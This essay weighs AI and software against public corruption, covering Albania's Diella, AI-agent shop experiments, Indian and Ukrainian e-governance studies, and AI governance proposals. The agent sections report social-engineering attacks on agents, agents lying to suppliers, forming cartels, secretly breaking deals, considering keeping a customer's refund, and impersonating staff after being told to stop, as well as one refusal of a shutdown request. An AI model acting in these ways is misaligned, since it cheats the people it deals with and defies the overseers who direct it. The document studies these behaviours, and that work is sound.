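A widely read story that Diella took a bribe of 14 bitcoins and was arrested by police is false. *How "Diella" Was Used by the Russian Pravda Network to Spread Disinformation* (Karaj, 2026), a Tirana Times article, traces it to a joke that a Croatian satirical site published in early December 2025. On 5 December the Pravda network, about 90 websites that automatically translate and republish pro-Kremlin material, presented the joke as news in several languages, including Albanian. The network ran the story at least five times. Days later Vyacheslav Volodin, the speaker of Russia's lower house, repeated it at a meeting with Vladimir Putin as proof of the dangers of AI.

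The real investigation became public on 16 December, less than two weeks after the hoax. Pravda then reused a *New York Times* article about the accusations against AKSHI's officials, which made the invented story look more plausible. The two stories are easy to confuse. In the real case, prosecutors accuse people at the agency behind Diella but do not allege that anyone bribed the software.

### The government's figures and its critics

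When Rama presented the new procurement model on 17 November 2026, he argued that scandals give a misleading picture. One failed operation becomes a national story, he said, while 60,000 successful ones a year go unreported. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar* gives his speech, including these figures:

| Measure | Albania | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures negotiated directly, without a public notice | 2.4% in 2025 | 31% in 2012 |
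| Contracts with only one bid, 2025 | 23% | 32.3% in the EU |
| Contracts won by small and medium-sized companies | 93% | 46% in the EU |
| Score for procurement from SIGMA, a programme of the OECD and the EU | 81 out of 100 | The highest in the region |

The first figure is the most impressive. A public notice lets outsiders compete and gives journalists something to examine, so a fall from 31% to 2.4% is a real improvement if the data are right. But the figure is a share of procedures, not of spending. If a state runs 1,000 procedures and negotiates 24 of them without notice, and those 24 are on average ten times as large as the rest, they account for about 20% of the spending.

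The other figures are little evidence for or against the kind of scheme that prosecutors describe at AKSHI. A rigged tender with two sham competitors counts as having three bids. Soft & Solution's revenue is well below the EU's €50 million limit for a medium-sized company, so its contracts may well have counted among the 93%. Rama acknowledged that the EU's economy has a different structure. Another problem with the comparison to surgery is that people usually notice a failed operation, whereas a well-rigged tender looks like an honest one.

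Rama did not credit Diella with these results. The reform behind them began long before Diella, and he presented AI as the next stage. Under the plan, each company will have a virtual file that draws on more than 40 public registers, so bidders will no longer have to collect certificates from separate offices. Diella will also oversee technical specifications, limit prices and the evaluation of bids. This plan targets the alleged rigging better than the 2025 promise did, because it covers the steps before bidding, where much of that rigging took place. Tenders will increasingly go through the central purchasing body, so there will be fewer offices to watch, but control of that one office will be far more valuable.

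Keeping people in charge of the decisions makes it clear whom to blame, which answers part of Hazizaj's objection. But a bidder can still bribe the person who decides. Diella's advice would restrain a dishonest official only if ignoring it had consequences, such as having to publish a reason each time. The government has not fully explained how the oversight will work.

Critics doubt that restraint was ever the purpose. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, calls Diella a smokescreen for a petty scheme to embezzle public money. When Rama appointed Diella, one Facebook user predicted that the stealing would continue and Diella would be blamed. The legal scholar Andi Hoxhaj, who is more patient, told the *New York Times* that he understood the scepticism but that the government had not interfered in the investigation of AKSHI.

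Hoxhaj's point has some merit, although prosecutors deserve most of the credit for exposing the agency. Sula's accusation goes beyond the evidence, because nobody has shown that the government created Diella to hide the AKSHI contracts. The dates support a milder criticism. Rama said the state was ready to start building the necessary system fourteen months after he announced that an AI would award every public tender.

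## AI agents put in charge of money and rules

Diella apparently has not yet chosen a contractor, so it provides no evidence of how an AI decides when people pressure it. There is evidence from several small experiments in which an AI agent (a language model that can take actions as well as answer questions) guarded money or ran a business while people tried to influence it.

### Freysa's prize fund

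Freysa was an AI agent guarding a prize fund in a game that opened on 22 November 2024. Bitcoinist reports that its one instruction was not to transfer money under any circumstances. Anyone could pay to send it a message, and a player who persuaded it to release the fund would keep the money. According to SourcePulse's *agent by 0xfreysa*, a summary of the game's public code, the fund started at $3,000 and the first message cost $10. Each message raised the fee by 0.78%, up to $4,500. The fund received 70% of every fee, and the developers kept the rest.

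A player won within a week. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* reports a prize of $47,316.05 after 482 attempts by 195 players, and a final fee of $449.22.

The prize rose with the fee, which made the rising fee a weaker defence than it looks. At the end, paying $449 for a chance at $47,316 made sense for anyone who thought their chance of winning was better than 1 in 105. Under the published formula, the ratio of prize to fee falls from 300 towards about 90 (0.7 ÷ 0.0078) but never below it, so a player with a 1-in-80 chance would have had reason to try at any point in the game.

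Freysa refused 481 of the 482 messages (99.8%), but a guard that can lose the entire fund with one mistake needs a much better record. The game continued in further rounds, called Acts, and according to Alchemy's *Freysa*, some of their funds reached six and seven figures.

### Project Vend

In 2025 Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It worked with Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by giving them real businesses. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers' messages. Andon's staff restocked the shop.

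Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave. Anthropic reports that it refused orders for harmful items but handed out many discount codes and gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. Its worst loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. When one employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when 99% of customers were staff, Claudius agreed and announced the end of discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

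Some of the agent's mistakes had nothing to do with pressure. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and for a while it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. The shop's losses are therefore a poor measure of how easily people could manipulate the agent.

For the second phase, Anthropic moved to Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave the agent, Claudius, better records and a web browser. Weekly losses became rare, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) credits much of the improvement to a rule requiring Claudius to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and remarks that "bureaucracy matters". Claudius still could not pay suppliers, so a person had to approve each purchase.

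Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. It set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.

| What Claudius gave customers | Change after the CEO's arrival |
|---|---|
| Discounts | Down by about 80% |
| Free items | Down by half |
| Refunds | Tripled |
| Store credits | Doubled |

The first two rows are weak evidence of success, because a discount gives up only part of the price while a refund or store credit gives up all of it. Seymour Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but granted about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite having Seymour Cash as its chief executive. The two agents ran on the same model, so they tended to miss the same things. For example, both welcomed a contract to fix the price of onions months ahead until an employee told them that a 1958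 law forbids such deals.

A second check helps most when it fails on different occasions from the first. If two supervisors each believe one false claim in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one false claim in a hundred will convince both. One in ten still will if they always believe the same claims.

The employees found other weaknesses too. During a vote on what to name the chief executive, Claudius announced that an employee had won the job itself, without having to buy votes as someone taking over a DAO would. The project's overseers had to take back control.

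### Newsrooms, a store and a café

Discounts also fell in the second phase because Anthropic's employees were getting bored with asking for them, so the company lent the system to new opponents, reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. The agents there, again a shopkeeper and a chief executive, started with $1,000. Futurism recounts that they bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and that reporters got them to give away the entire stock. *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (Toohey, 2025) reports that the shop was more than $1,000 in the red after three weeks. Persuasion and false claims of authority worked in the newsroom, as they had in the office and in Freysa's game.

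About 25 journalists at *Fortune* tested Andon's purchasing agent, Vendo, before the magazine's conference at the start of June 2026. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana and rejected a forged letter of authorisation. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything in a rush on the last night.

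Vendo also refused when a journalist told it to shut down and hand control to a human. This was probably right, since the journalist was a customer with no authority to close the shop. But an agent that doubts claims of authority will sometimes doubt its real owner's, so the owner needs a way to stop it that doesn't depend on convincing it, such as a switch on the server.

Andon had meanwhile moved on to larger businesses. In April 2026 an agent named Mona, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, opened a café in Stockholm. It obtained permits and hired baristas, but it also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, as well as canned tomatoes that weren't used in any dish on the menu. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports Andon's explanation that the model forgot old orders once they no longer fitted in its working memory. The café lost about $6,000 before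 Andon replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2026) describes a different fault after the café switched from Gemini to GPT-5.5. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon, says Gemini accepted a customer's claim to a 99% discount, while GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate. But GPT-5.5 also turned down an influencer who offered publicity in return for something free, which Petersson thought might have been a good deal. A welfare office with the same caution would turn away people who qualify but lack the right papers. The café's accounts don't show which model did better, because Gemini was in charge during the crowds and publicity of the opening weeks.

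The San Francisco store, Andon Market, runs on Claude models and has $100,000 to spend. Between early March and 22 June 2026 it took $17,194 in sales, while the agent's use of the models cost $15,744, equal to 92% of its sales. It still hadn't made a profit in August. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, sees the store only as marketing for Andon. That may be so, but Andon showed these accounts at a conference, which a company that wanted only good publicity would be unlikely to do.

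### Bribing and deceiving

People got free goods from Claudius without bribing it. A bribe gives an official a private reason to break a rule, whereas deception can defeat even an official who is trying to apply the rule faithfully, because it changes what the official believes. Good salaries and the threat of prison discourage bribery, but they would not have helped Claudius. It needed a way to check people's claims against a source they didn't control, such as a staff list or a call to the supposed boss.

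An agent with no private interests can still be dishonest. In Vending-Bench, Andon's simulation of a vending business, agents formed price cartels and lied to suppliers, though nobody had told them to. Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then considered keeping the money because "every dollar counts". That would have cheated the customer, though it wouldn't have been corruption in the strict sense, because the profit would have gone to the business.

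Fixed code and language models have opposite strengths. The DAO's program paid the same member over and over because it didn't check whether the payments made sense. A language model handling the withdrawals could have refused a third payment of 10 ether to someone who owned only 10. But no message could have made a program without a payment instruction release Freysa's fund. Such a program would be nearly useless, though, since it could never pay anyone who deserved the money.

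An AI is worth having where the right answer depends on reasons that nobody listed in advance. It can respond to those reasons only if it takes account of what people tell it. Claudius and Seymour Cash dropped the illegal onion contract because an employee messaged them about the law, but they also lost stock because of messages from other employees. The agents could have looked up the law, but they often had no way to check a customer's claim about a colleague's promise.

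Designers can limit the damage by putting fixed rules around the AI. A checkout that rejected any price below cost would have prevented the losses on tungsten, whatever price Claudius offered. But it would also have stopped the shop from selling milk below cost on its last day before expiry. A person could be allowed to waive the rule in such cases, but customers could then try to persuade that person to waive it for them.

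### The same weakness in every copy

Andon also runs radio stations with AI hosts. In June 2026 a listener asked the Gemini station for a marching song of the Nazi-era German army, and it played the song. To see how often this would happen, Andon copied the station's whole history into a simulation and repeated the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it. So a request that works on one copy of Grok will usually work on another.

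If many offices use the same model, a fraudster can reuse any story that fools it. Suppose 200 offices hand out small grants, and a typical false story fools 1% of officials. Someone who tells a story in every office will get about two grants and may well be caught. If all the offices instead use one model, and one story in a hundred fools it, the average is still two grants per story. But a fraudster can try a hundred stories on one copy and take the one that works to all 200 offices. If the model is sold to the public, the fraudster can test stories at home.

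An advantage of identical copies is that one update can protect every office overnight once somebody notices the fraud. Using several different models would also help, provided they fail in different ways. Anthropic warned after the first phase that odd behaviour could cascade if agents built on similar models go wrong for similar reasons.

### Whether newer models resist better

Petersson told *Fortune* that after six months the vending machine in Anthropic's office was running so well that it had become a bit boring, and that he now doubts people could do much better. Vendo rejected the forged letter and GPT-5.5 was hard to sway at the café, which also suggests that agents are getting better at resisting manipulation.

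Results from the current version of Andon's test are less encouraging. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the test, in which a model runs a simulated business for a year and must deal with problems such as dishonest suppliers. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both did worse on it than the older Opus 4.7. Petersson links the drop in Opus 4.8 to Anthropic's decision to remove some training in business skills. If he is right, a model can lose such abilities from one version to the next while its developer pursues another goal. But the score is only indirect evidence about resistance, because it also depends on pricing and stock control.

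An AI agent can score higher by deceiving others. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (July 2026) describes a contest in which Claude Opus 5 made a record $11,182. The model signed price-fixing agreements with its rivals while secretly undercutting them, and broke 11 deals in all. Fraudsters can use the newest models too, so an official's AI has to improve faster than theirs.

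The trials are also too small to show that a model is safe. A model that gave in 11% of the time would still get through 25 trials without a failure about 5% of the time. The number of attempts matters as much as the failure rate. Suppose one model gives in to 1 message in 500 and its successor to 1 in 5,000. After 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 63% for the first model and about 10% for its successor. After 5,000 attempts, which software can easily make, the successor's chance also reaches 63%. Limiting attempts, or requiring a named person behind each one, may therefore protect an office more than the next model would.

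### From a shop to a ministry

In some ways these trials make AI look weaker than it would be in government. Anthropic added no special defences against manipulation and invited people to attack the AI. Customers could try again after every refusal and risked only embarrassment in front of colleagues, while someone who lies to a tax office can go to prison.

But the attackers mostly wanted fun or free snacks. Andon's seven vending machines had taken in a little over $14,000 in total by August 2025, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A company that wants a motorway contract can spend far more than that on finding a weakness. A shop's bank balance also exposes bad decisions within weeks, while a ministry may never find out that it overpaid for a road.

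The owners of these shops agreed to bear the losses, but the experiments also affected other people. Mona posed as Andon employees in emails to the alcohol licensing office, then did it again under another colleague's name after being told to stop, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that such experiments burden outsiders, such as suppliers and the police, who never agreed to take part. Citizens would also be affected without their agreement whenever a government tried out an AI on them.

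These agents came closest to ruling on a person's rights in August 2026, when Andon Market dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) explains in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the store's agent, Luna, had written an attendance policy months earlier and lost track of it. Andon's staff told Luna to search its memory for the policy, then asked whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon therefore decided when Luna applied its rule and to which employee. Andon was also the legal employer, so the worker had the protection of an ordinary contract.

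## Where automation did reduce corruption

The best evidence that software can reduce corruption comes from programmes that didn't use AI. They used a payments database, fingerprint readers and tender websites, and researchers compared places that had the new system with places that didn't. Much of this research was done in India, where three states introduced their systems first in areas that researchers had picked by lottery.

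### Paying wages against a list of names

India's rural jobs scheme promises every rural household 100 days of manual work a year at the minimum wage. In Bihar, one of the poorest states, village councils used to receive the money in advance. When it ran out, they asked for more, and officials at two higher levels had to approve the request. A council had to declare that it had spent the last payment, but not on whom. It supplied the names months later, when workers might have moved away or forgotten how long they had worked. This made it easy to claim wages for "ghost workers", who did not exist or had done no work.

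From September 2012, councils in some areas received wage money only after entering each worker's name and pay in a database. The entry triggered the transfer, so intermediate officials no longer had to approve it. The state had earlier told those officials to top up any account that fell below 100,000 rupees, but they had ignored the instruction.

Cutting out a village official's superiors could have increased theft. Suppose the official steals 100 rupees and has to pass 60 to them. Once they lose their hold over him, he keeps the whole 100, which gives him more reason to steal. The reform would reduce theft only if the threat of quicker audits outweighed this added incentive.

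In *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (2020), Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues tested this in 195 subdistricts with 33 million people. A lottery gave 69 of the subdistricts the new system. Over seven months, the scheme's spending was 24% lower there than in the others. To find out whether villagers had lost work, the researchers surveyed 9,670 households and sent people to look for 4,165 of the scheme's building projects. Households reported no less work, and the surveyors found just as many projects.

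Only about 3% of households had worked for the scheme in those months, so the survey's estimates are rough, and its wage data alone could not rule out a fall of a third. The researchers therefore looked for theft directly. They compared six million names in the scheme's records with a census and found 5% fewer unmatched workers in the reformed areas. The median local official there also declared about 14% less wealth the following year, though officials were reporting their own wealth. Santhosh Mathew, one of the five researchers, had helped design the reform as a senior civil servant in Bihar. Together, the measures are convincing evidence that theft fell, but how much it fell is less certain.

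The savings went to the treasury, and villagers were paid later. At first, wages took about 70 days to arrive in the other subdistricts and 46 days longer under the new system. Village officials put off the trip to the office where they entered the data, and banks let small payment requests pile up before processing them.

Local officials lobbied against the reform, and Bihar dropped it in April 2013. The only figures available at the time showed lower spending and later pay, so the scheme appeared to be failing. The survey results came afterwards and helped the national government argue for a similar system across India. Wage spending fell by 19% where that system was introduced and was still down several years later. Officials had apparently not learned to evade it, although nobody surveyed households to check that genuine work had continued.

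### Fingerprints in Andhra Pradesh

Andhra Pradesh's reform changed how workers collected their wages. Suppose a worker earns 100 rupees. A dishonest official reports 150, pays the worker 90 and keeps 60. Officials could do this because many workers, especially those who couldn't read, left their post office passbooks with them. Under the new system, a local woman working for a bank's contractor paid the wages in the village, and workers identified themselves with a card and a fingerprint.

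*Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) covers 157 subdistricts with a combined population of 19 million. Of these subdistricts, 112 received the cards early. After two years, households there earned 24% more from the jobs scheme, while the government spent no more than before. The paper estimates that the share of money going astray fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%. Workers also got their pay six to ten days sooner. The estimated fall in theft was worth $38.5 million a year, more than nine times what the system cost.

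Most of the gain came from real people whose names officials had used to claim wages without giving them any work. Once such a person held a card, officials could no longer collect the money secretly, so many gave these people real jobs. Budget caps probably stopped officials from inventing more claims to make up for the loss.

Fingerprints don't explain all of the improvement. In villages that switched, people without cards also got their pay faster, which suggests that the new paymasters sped up payment. Theft fell only among households with cards. The comparison between people with and without cards is weaker than the main one, because cards weren't assigned by lottery within villages and active workers were more likely to sign up.

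After two years, half of the payments still went through the old system. Even in villages that had switched, people without a card could collect their wages against a paper list. Muralidharan and colleagues at first considered this a loophole, and it may have kept some ghost workers on the payroll. They came to think it had protected people who couldn't get a card or whose fingerprints the machine failed to read.

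### Wrongful exclusion in Jharkhand

The state of Jharkhand was stricter. In an article for Ideas for India, the same three researchers describe how it put electronic machines in the shops that sell subsidised food. Customers had to link their ration to Aadhaar, India's national identity number, and scan a finger. In a second phase, the state used the machines' records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and delivered less to shops that should have had plenty. If a dealer had already sold that grain illegally, customers could get less than their full ration.

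*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) reports that corruption fell, but that between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate recipients lost their benefits at some point during the reforms. The Wire reports a death in a family whose ration card the state had cancelled. The state's food minister confirmed that the card was cancelled because it had not been linked to Aadhaar.

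Spending figures cannot separate savings from removing ghosts from savings from excluding real families. Suppose a district has 1,000 ration cards, of which 60 belong to ghosts and 80 to real families who can't complete the check. A compulsory check cuts spending by 14%, but more than half of that comes from denying food to people entitled to it. If cardholders can use paper instead, spending falls by 6% at most, and by less if some ghosts use paper too. A government that judged the two designs by money saved would pick the one that leaves 80 families without rations. It would discover the mistake only if someone surveyed the families, as was done in Bihar and Andhra Pradesh.

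The families could in principle go to court, but in September 2018 India's Supreme Court allowed governments to require Aadhaar for welfare benefits. Even a favourable judgment would have come too late for a household that needed grain that month. Letting shopkeepers hand over the ration and record the exception would have helped more, although some would have abused that permission.

### Tenders on a website

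Before road tenders in India went online, officials could choose a winner by disqualifying everyone else. *Can Electronic Procurement Improve Infrastructure Provision?* (Lewis-Faupel, Neggers and colleagues, 2016) examines 188 rural road contracts in Uttar Pradesh. Officials had disqualified bidders in 24 of them, and in all 24 only one company remained. Contractors also complained that people had physically stopped them from submitting bids.

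Nine Indian states moved these tenders online between 2004 and 2009. Contractors could find tenders and submit bids from anywhere, and officials could not see names or prices until they finished the technical checks. Indonesia's public works ministry made a similar change province by province. The researchers compared how results changed in places that had switched and places that hadn't yet, using more than 20,000 Indian contracts and 14,000 Indonesian tenders.

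| Result | India | Indonesia |
|---|---|---|
| Price | No significant change | No significant change |
| Finished roads that passed their first inspection | Up from 83% to about 95% | No data |
| Construction projects finished late | No significant change | Down from 96% to about 80% |

In both countries, companies from outside the area won more often. In India, at least half of the improvement in quality came from better contractors winning, and the rest from the same contractors doing better work. Prices may have stayed the same because the rules still gave the contract to the cheapest qualified bidder. Officials still decided who was qualified.

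This evidence is weaker than that from the Indian payment experiments because governments chose when to switch. Andhra Pradesh, one of the first states to switch, was already a leader in technology. Inspections of 1,783 completed Indian roads showed improvement, but inspections of unfinished roads did not. The estimated effect on delays in Indonesia is imprecise.

*The Impact of the Prozorro Procurement System on the Ukrainian Economy* (Niewiadomska, 2025) traces Ukraine's procurement system, ProZorro, to a group of activists and data experts during the 2014 uprising against President Yanukovych. From August 2016, every public body had to use it. Electronic auctions became the normal method, and anyone could download the details of each purchase. ProZorro cost about 4.7 million euros to build and launch, while public purchases came to about 15% of national income.

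Kovalchuk, Kenny and Snyder (2019), in *Examining the Impact of E-Procurement in Ukraine*, compared 77,236 large competitive tenders from before and after the switch to ProZorro. Final prices averaged 9.4% below officials' estimates before the switch and 12.7% below them afterwards. Contracts also took about four days less to sign. The effect on the number of bidders is less clear, because the raw average fell from 2.79 to 2.74 and the researchers found an increase only after allowing for trends over time.

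The savings figure is also open to some doubt, because officials write the estimates it is measured against. If an official estimates a job worth 100 at 130 and pays 115, the reported saving is 11.5%, even though the official overpaid by 15. The reform also banned contracts above the estimate, so the average saving would have risen somewhat even if nothing else had changed.

In a commentary, the Center for Global Development, which published the study, regrets that Ukraine introduced the new law and platform together, so nobody can separate their effects. It adds that the government was reforming 15% of its economy in wartime and evidently had higher priorities than research.

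Later studies avoid some of these problems. Kyiv School of Economics' *The Prozorro Impact* (2022) examined prices for 40 groups of commonly bought goods. After Russia's full-scale invasion, the government let public bodies buy many things outside Prozorro, so the economists could compare prices inside and outside the system. They estimated that tenders inside it saved more than 5%. Buyers outside it may have been in more of a hurry, which would exaggerate the difference. EconPol's *Online Public Procurement System Reduces Collusion in Ukraine* reports a study by Bruno Baranek, Leon Musolff and Vitezslav Titl, who looked for signs of collusion between bidders and concluded that the reform had reduced it. Members of the public can also post reviews of a tender, and the researchers found little evidence that companies used these to sabotage rivals.

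### Bitcoin's limit of 21 million

Bitcoin was the first blockchain currency, and it has kept one rule since 2009 that no official administers. Whoever adds a block to its ledger receives new bitcoins. The reward began at 50 and halves every 210,000 blocks, or roughly every four years. The total can therefore never exceed

210,000 × (50 + 25 + 12.5 + …) = 210,000 × 100 = 21 million.

By December 2026 just over 20 million existed, as the schedule predicts.

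Bitcoin's code did fail once, in August 2010, when someone used an arithmetic error to create 184 billion bitcoins. Within hours its pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, released a corrected version. Miners switched to it, and within about a day they had built a longer ledger in which those coins had never existed. The original program had accepted the coins, so people saved the limit on the number of bitcoins by choosing to run a different program. They did it to restore a rule that everyone already understood, whereas Ethereum's users overrode their code in 2016 to return investors' money.

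Thousands of computers check every Bitcoin block and reject any that pays its miner too much. Miners who wanted a bigger reward would have to persuade other users to install new software, and people who own bitcoins have good reason to refuse, because extra coins would dilute theirs. Miners cannot outvote them. In 2017 most large miners and many companies agreed to double the capacity of Bitcoin's blocks, a change unrelated to the limit on new coins, but gave up when too many users would not go along.

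So the limit depends on the people who choose which code to run. The code lets them refuse a change without effort and lets anyone spot a violation by adding up the ledger. It needs no price, photograph or certificate from outside, so there is no input for anyone to fake.

The limit has not faced its hardest test. As the reward shrinks, miners will depend more on user fees. If those fees are too low to pay for the network's security, some users will have a credible argument for issuing more coins. The limit also does not prevent theft or fraud involving existing bitcoins.

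### Narrow steps, with people around them

The software in these programmes did small jobs that somebody else could check. Bihar's database produced a list of names early enough for an auditor to visit the village and ask for them, but it did not decide who deserved work. Auditors went to 64% of the village councils in the study's districts in the year to May 2013. Just after the experiment ended, they found irregularities in 10% of audits in the reformed areas and 5% elsewhere. Banerjee and colleagues think the higher rate reflects better detection, since their other measures indicate less theft in the reformed areas.

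The number of workers on Bihar's books fell, but the number of days claimed for each did not. This is what one would expect, since an auditor can check that a worker exists more easily than how many days she worked. Officials who lose one way of stealing may also switch to another that the software doesn't cover. Researchers looked for this in Bihar and Andhra Pradesh and found little. Bihar's district officials did not make up their losses in the areas without the new system. In Andhra Pradesh, the state did not shift money to subdistricts without cards, and people did not have to pay more bribes to get onto the pension list. But neither team could measure corruption in other government programmes. In the Indian road tenders, officials kept the power to disqualify bidders, which would be an obvious place for corruption to move.

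The success of a monitoring system depends as much on who runs it as on what it does. Romanian timber drivers learned to fool time-stamped photographs, but the same tool raised teachers' attendance in Indian schools run by a charity, where the teachers also had money at stake. Muralidharan and colleagues contrast this with a similar effort to monitor nurses. Once the government took over that effort from a charity, people with an interest in its failure subverted it.

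The state's leaders almost scrapped the smartcard project in 2013 after local officials kept passing complaints up to them. They kept it partly because of the researchers' study, in which 90% of the workers who had used the new system preferred it. About a fifth of the jobs scheme's wage money was still going missing in the areas with cards. The researchers suspect that this partial success helped the project survive, because local officials still gained something from running the scheme and had less reason to wreck the project.

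## Proposals to hand government or the allocation of value to AI

The reforms in India and Ukraine gave software small jobs and left the important decisions to people. Some writers would go much further and let AI vote, divide up money or govern. Their proposals range from a software assistant for each citizen to an institution that could pursue the same values for millions of years.

### Software delegates for citizens

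César Hidalgo introduced the idea of augmented democracy in 2018. Every citizen would have a digital twin, a program that predicts how that person would vote on each bill before parliament. According to *Augmented Democracy*, direct democracy has mostly failed because citizens give it too little attention. Madrid lets residents decide how to spend about €30 million, yet only a few proposals get more than a few dozen votes. Chile has asked citizens about senate bills online for over a decade, and each bill draws only a few thousand answers. Electing a representative saves time, but a voter who likes a party's tax policy has to accept its energy policy too.

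Hidalgo wants citizens to control their twins. They would choose the prediction software from an open market, correct its mistakes, and withdraw their data at any time. A provider of their choice would store the data, as with email. He proposes only unofficial trials with no legal force and says he does not want to replace existing democracies, although Swissinfo describes his talk as a proposal to replace politicians. Swissinfo also reports that two other researchers, Gersbach and Martinelli, have a similar plan for places that already hold many referendums, such as Switzerland and California.

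Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, tested how well such predictions work. During Brazil's 2022 election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes. The researchers trained six language models on half of the volunteers, then had each model predict the other half's choices from details such as age, sex, education and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time and three others about 70%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The models generally predicted better than simply assuming that people always support their own side's proposals. But they had not seen any earlier choices by the people they were predicting, so they gave the same forecast to everyone with the same profile rather than modelling each individual.

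All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than people without degrees. Uneven errors of this kind can change a result even when the average accuracy looks acceptable. Suppose 55% of citizens favour a bill. If every twin is right 75% of the time, the twins report support of

0.55 × 0.75 + 0.45 × 0.25 = 52.5%,

and the bill still passes. If they are right about 70% of supporters and 80% of opponents, they report

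0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 47.5%,

and it fails, although nobody has tampered with anything.

Ordinary errors would also hide tampering. Suppose 60% of citizens use one company's model, and the company switches one in twenty of their votes from no to yes. That moves 3% of all votes and changes the margin by six points. A citizen who noticed a wrong vote would probably assume it was an ordinary error, because the twin is wrong about one time in four anyway. Gudiño and colleagues point out that people can protect themselves by switching suppliers, but people first need a reason to switch. Hidalgo suggests that the market should publish each algorithm's accuracy and bias, which would help if somebody independent measured them.

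### AI voters in DAOs

Attackers have taken over DAOs cheaply because so few token holders vote. At Term, it took only $951. An AI delegate can consistently read every proposal. If 5% of tokens normally vote and AI delegates raised that to 40%, an attacker would need eight times as many tokens to outvote everyone else. This is a strong argument for AI voters, provided that nobody can persuade them to support the attacker.

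Some proposed uses are only advisory. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) describes systems that flag proposals whose code doesn't match their descriptions. Such a warning might have kept Tornado Cash's voters from approving a program that could destroy and replace itself.

*QOC DAO* (2025) proposes handing decisions entirely to AI in three steps. In the last step, each AI agent represents a group with a stake in the organisation and scores how well a proposal meets a list of weighted criteria. The combined score decides the outcome, and no person reviews it. The paper calls this kind of governance unbiased, but whoever sets the weights can settle many votes in advance without changing the agents. Suppose a proposal scores 8 for growth and 3 for safety, and needs 5.5 to pass. It gets 6.0 and passes if growth carries 60% of the weight, but gets 5.0 and fails if safety does.

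Capponi and colleagues had AI agents vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs, which *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) calls the most systematic test so far. Their paper, *DAO-AI* (2025), reports that the AI's vote matched the final outcome about 93% of the time. But if 93% of the proposals passed, a program that always voted yes would have done as well. Past outcomes are also a poor standard in the cases that matter most. The proposal that robbed Build Finance passed its vote, so an AI that matched the outcome would have supported the theft. *DAO-AI* also found that markets responded at least as well to decisions the AI endorsed as to those that people approved, which is better evidence because it does not treat the original vote as the right answer. Testing AI voters on known attacks mixed in with honest proposals would better show whether they make a DAO safer.

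### Acting on what people would want

Digital twins and AI voters try to reproduce what people choose now. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2004) proposed instead that a very powerful AI should act on what people would choose if they understood more. In his simplest example, a man named Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision without giving him the diamond he wanted.

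Yudkowsky's AI would extend this reasoning to all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", lived up to their own ideals and had matured in one another's company. It would act only where the results agreed. Three measures would make it cautious:

- **Spread** is how uncertain the prediction is.
- **Muddle** is how far a person's wishes contradict one another.
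- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to that person today.

Coherence does not require a simple majority, so a strong, settled wish of 10% of people could block a weak, confused wish of 60%. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If its predictions became too uncertain, it would call a programmer or shut down.

The essay's best argument is that anyone who programs a few moral principles into an all-powerful AI makes those principles permanent, including the wrong ones. Yudkowsky asks how Americans in 1800 would have reacted to the year 2000, and notes that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He therefore meant his method only as a starting point. It would first be used to work out what system humanity would want, and the answer could replace the method entirely.

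He also hoped to give people less reason to fight over the AI. He imagines religious extremists who are building one and are honest enough to worry that they might be wrong. If an unbeliever were building it instead, they would want him to look beyond his present opinions and consult everyone, so they should do the same. If an AI counted everyone's wishes equally, people would gain little by seizing the project, unless they could secretly change whose wishes counted.

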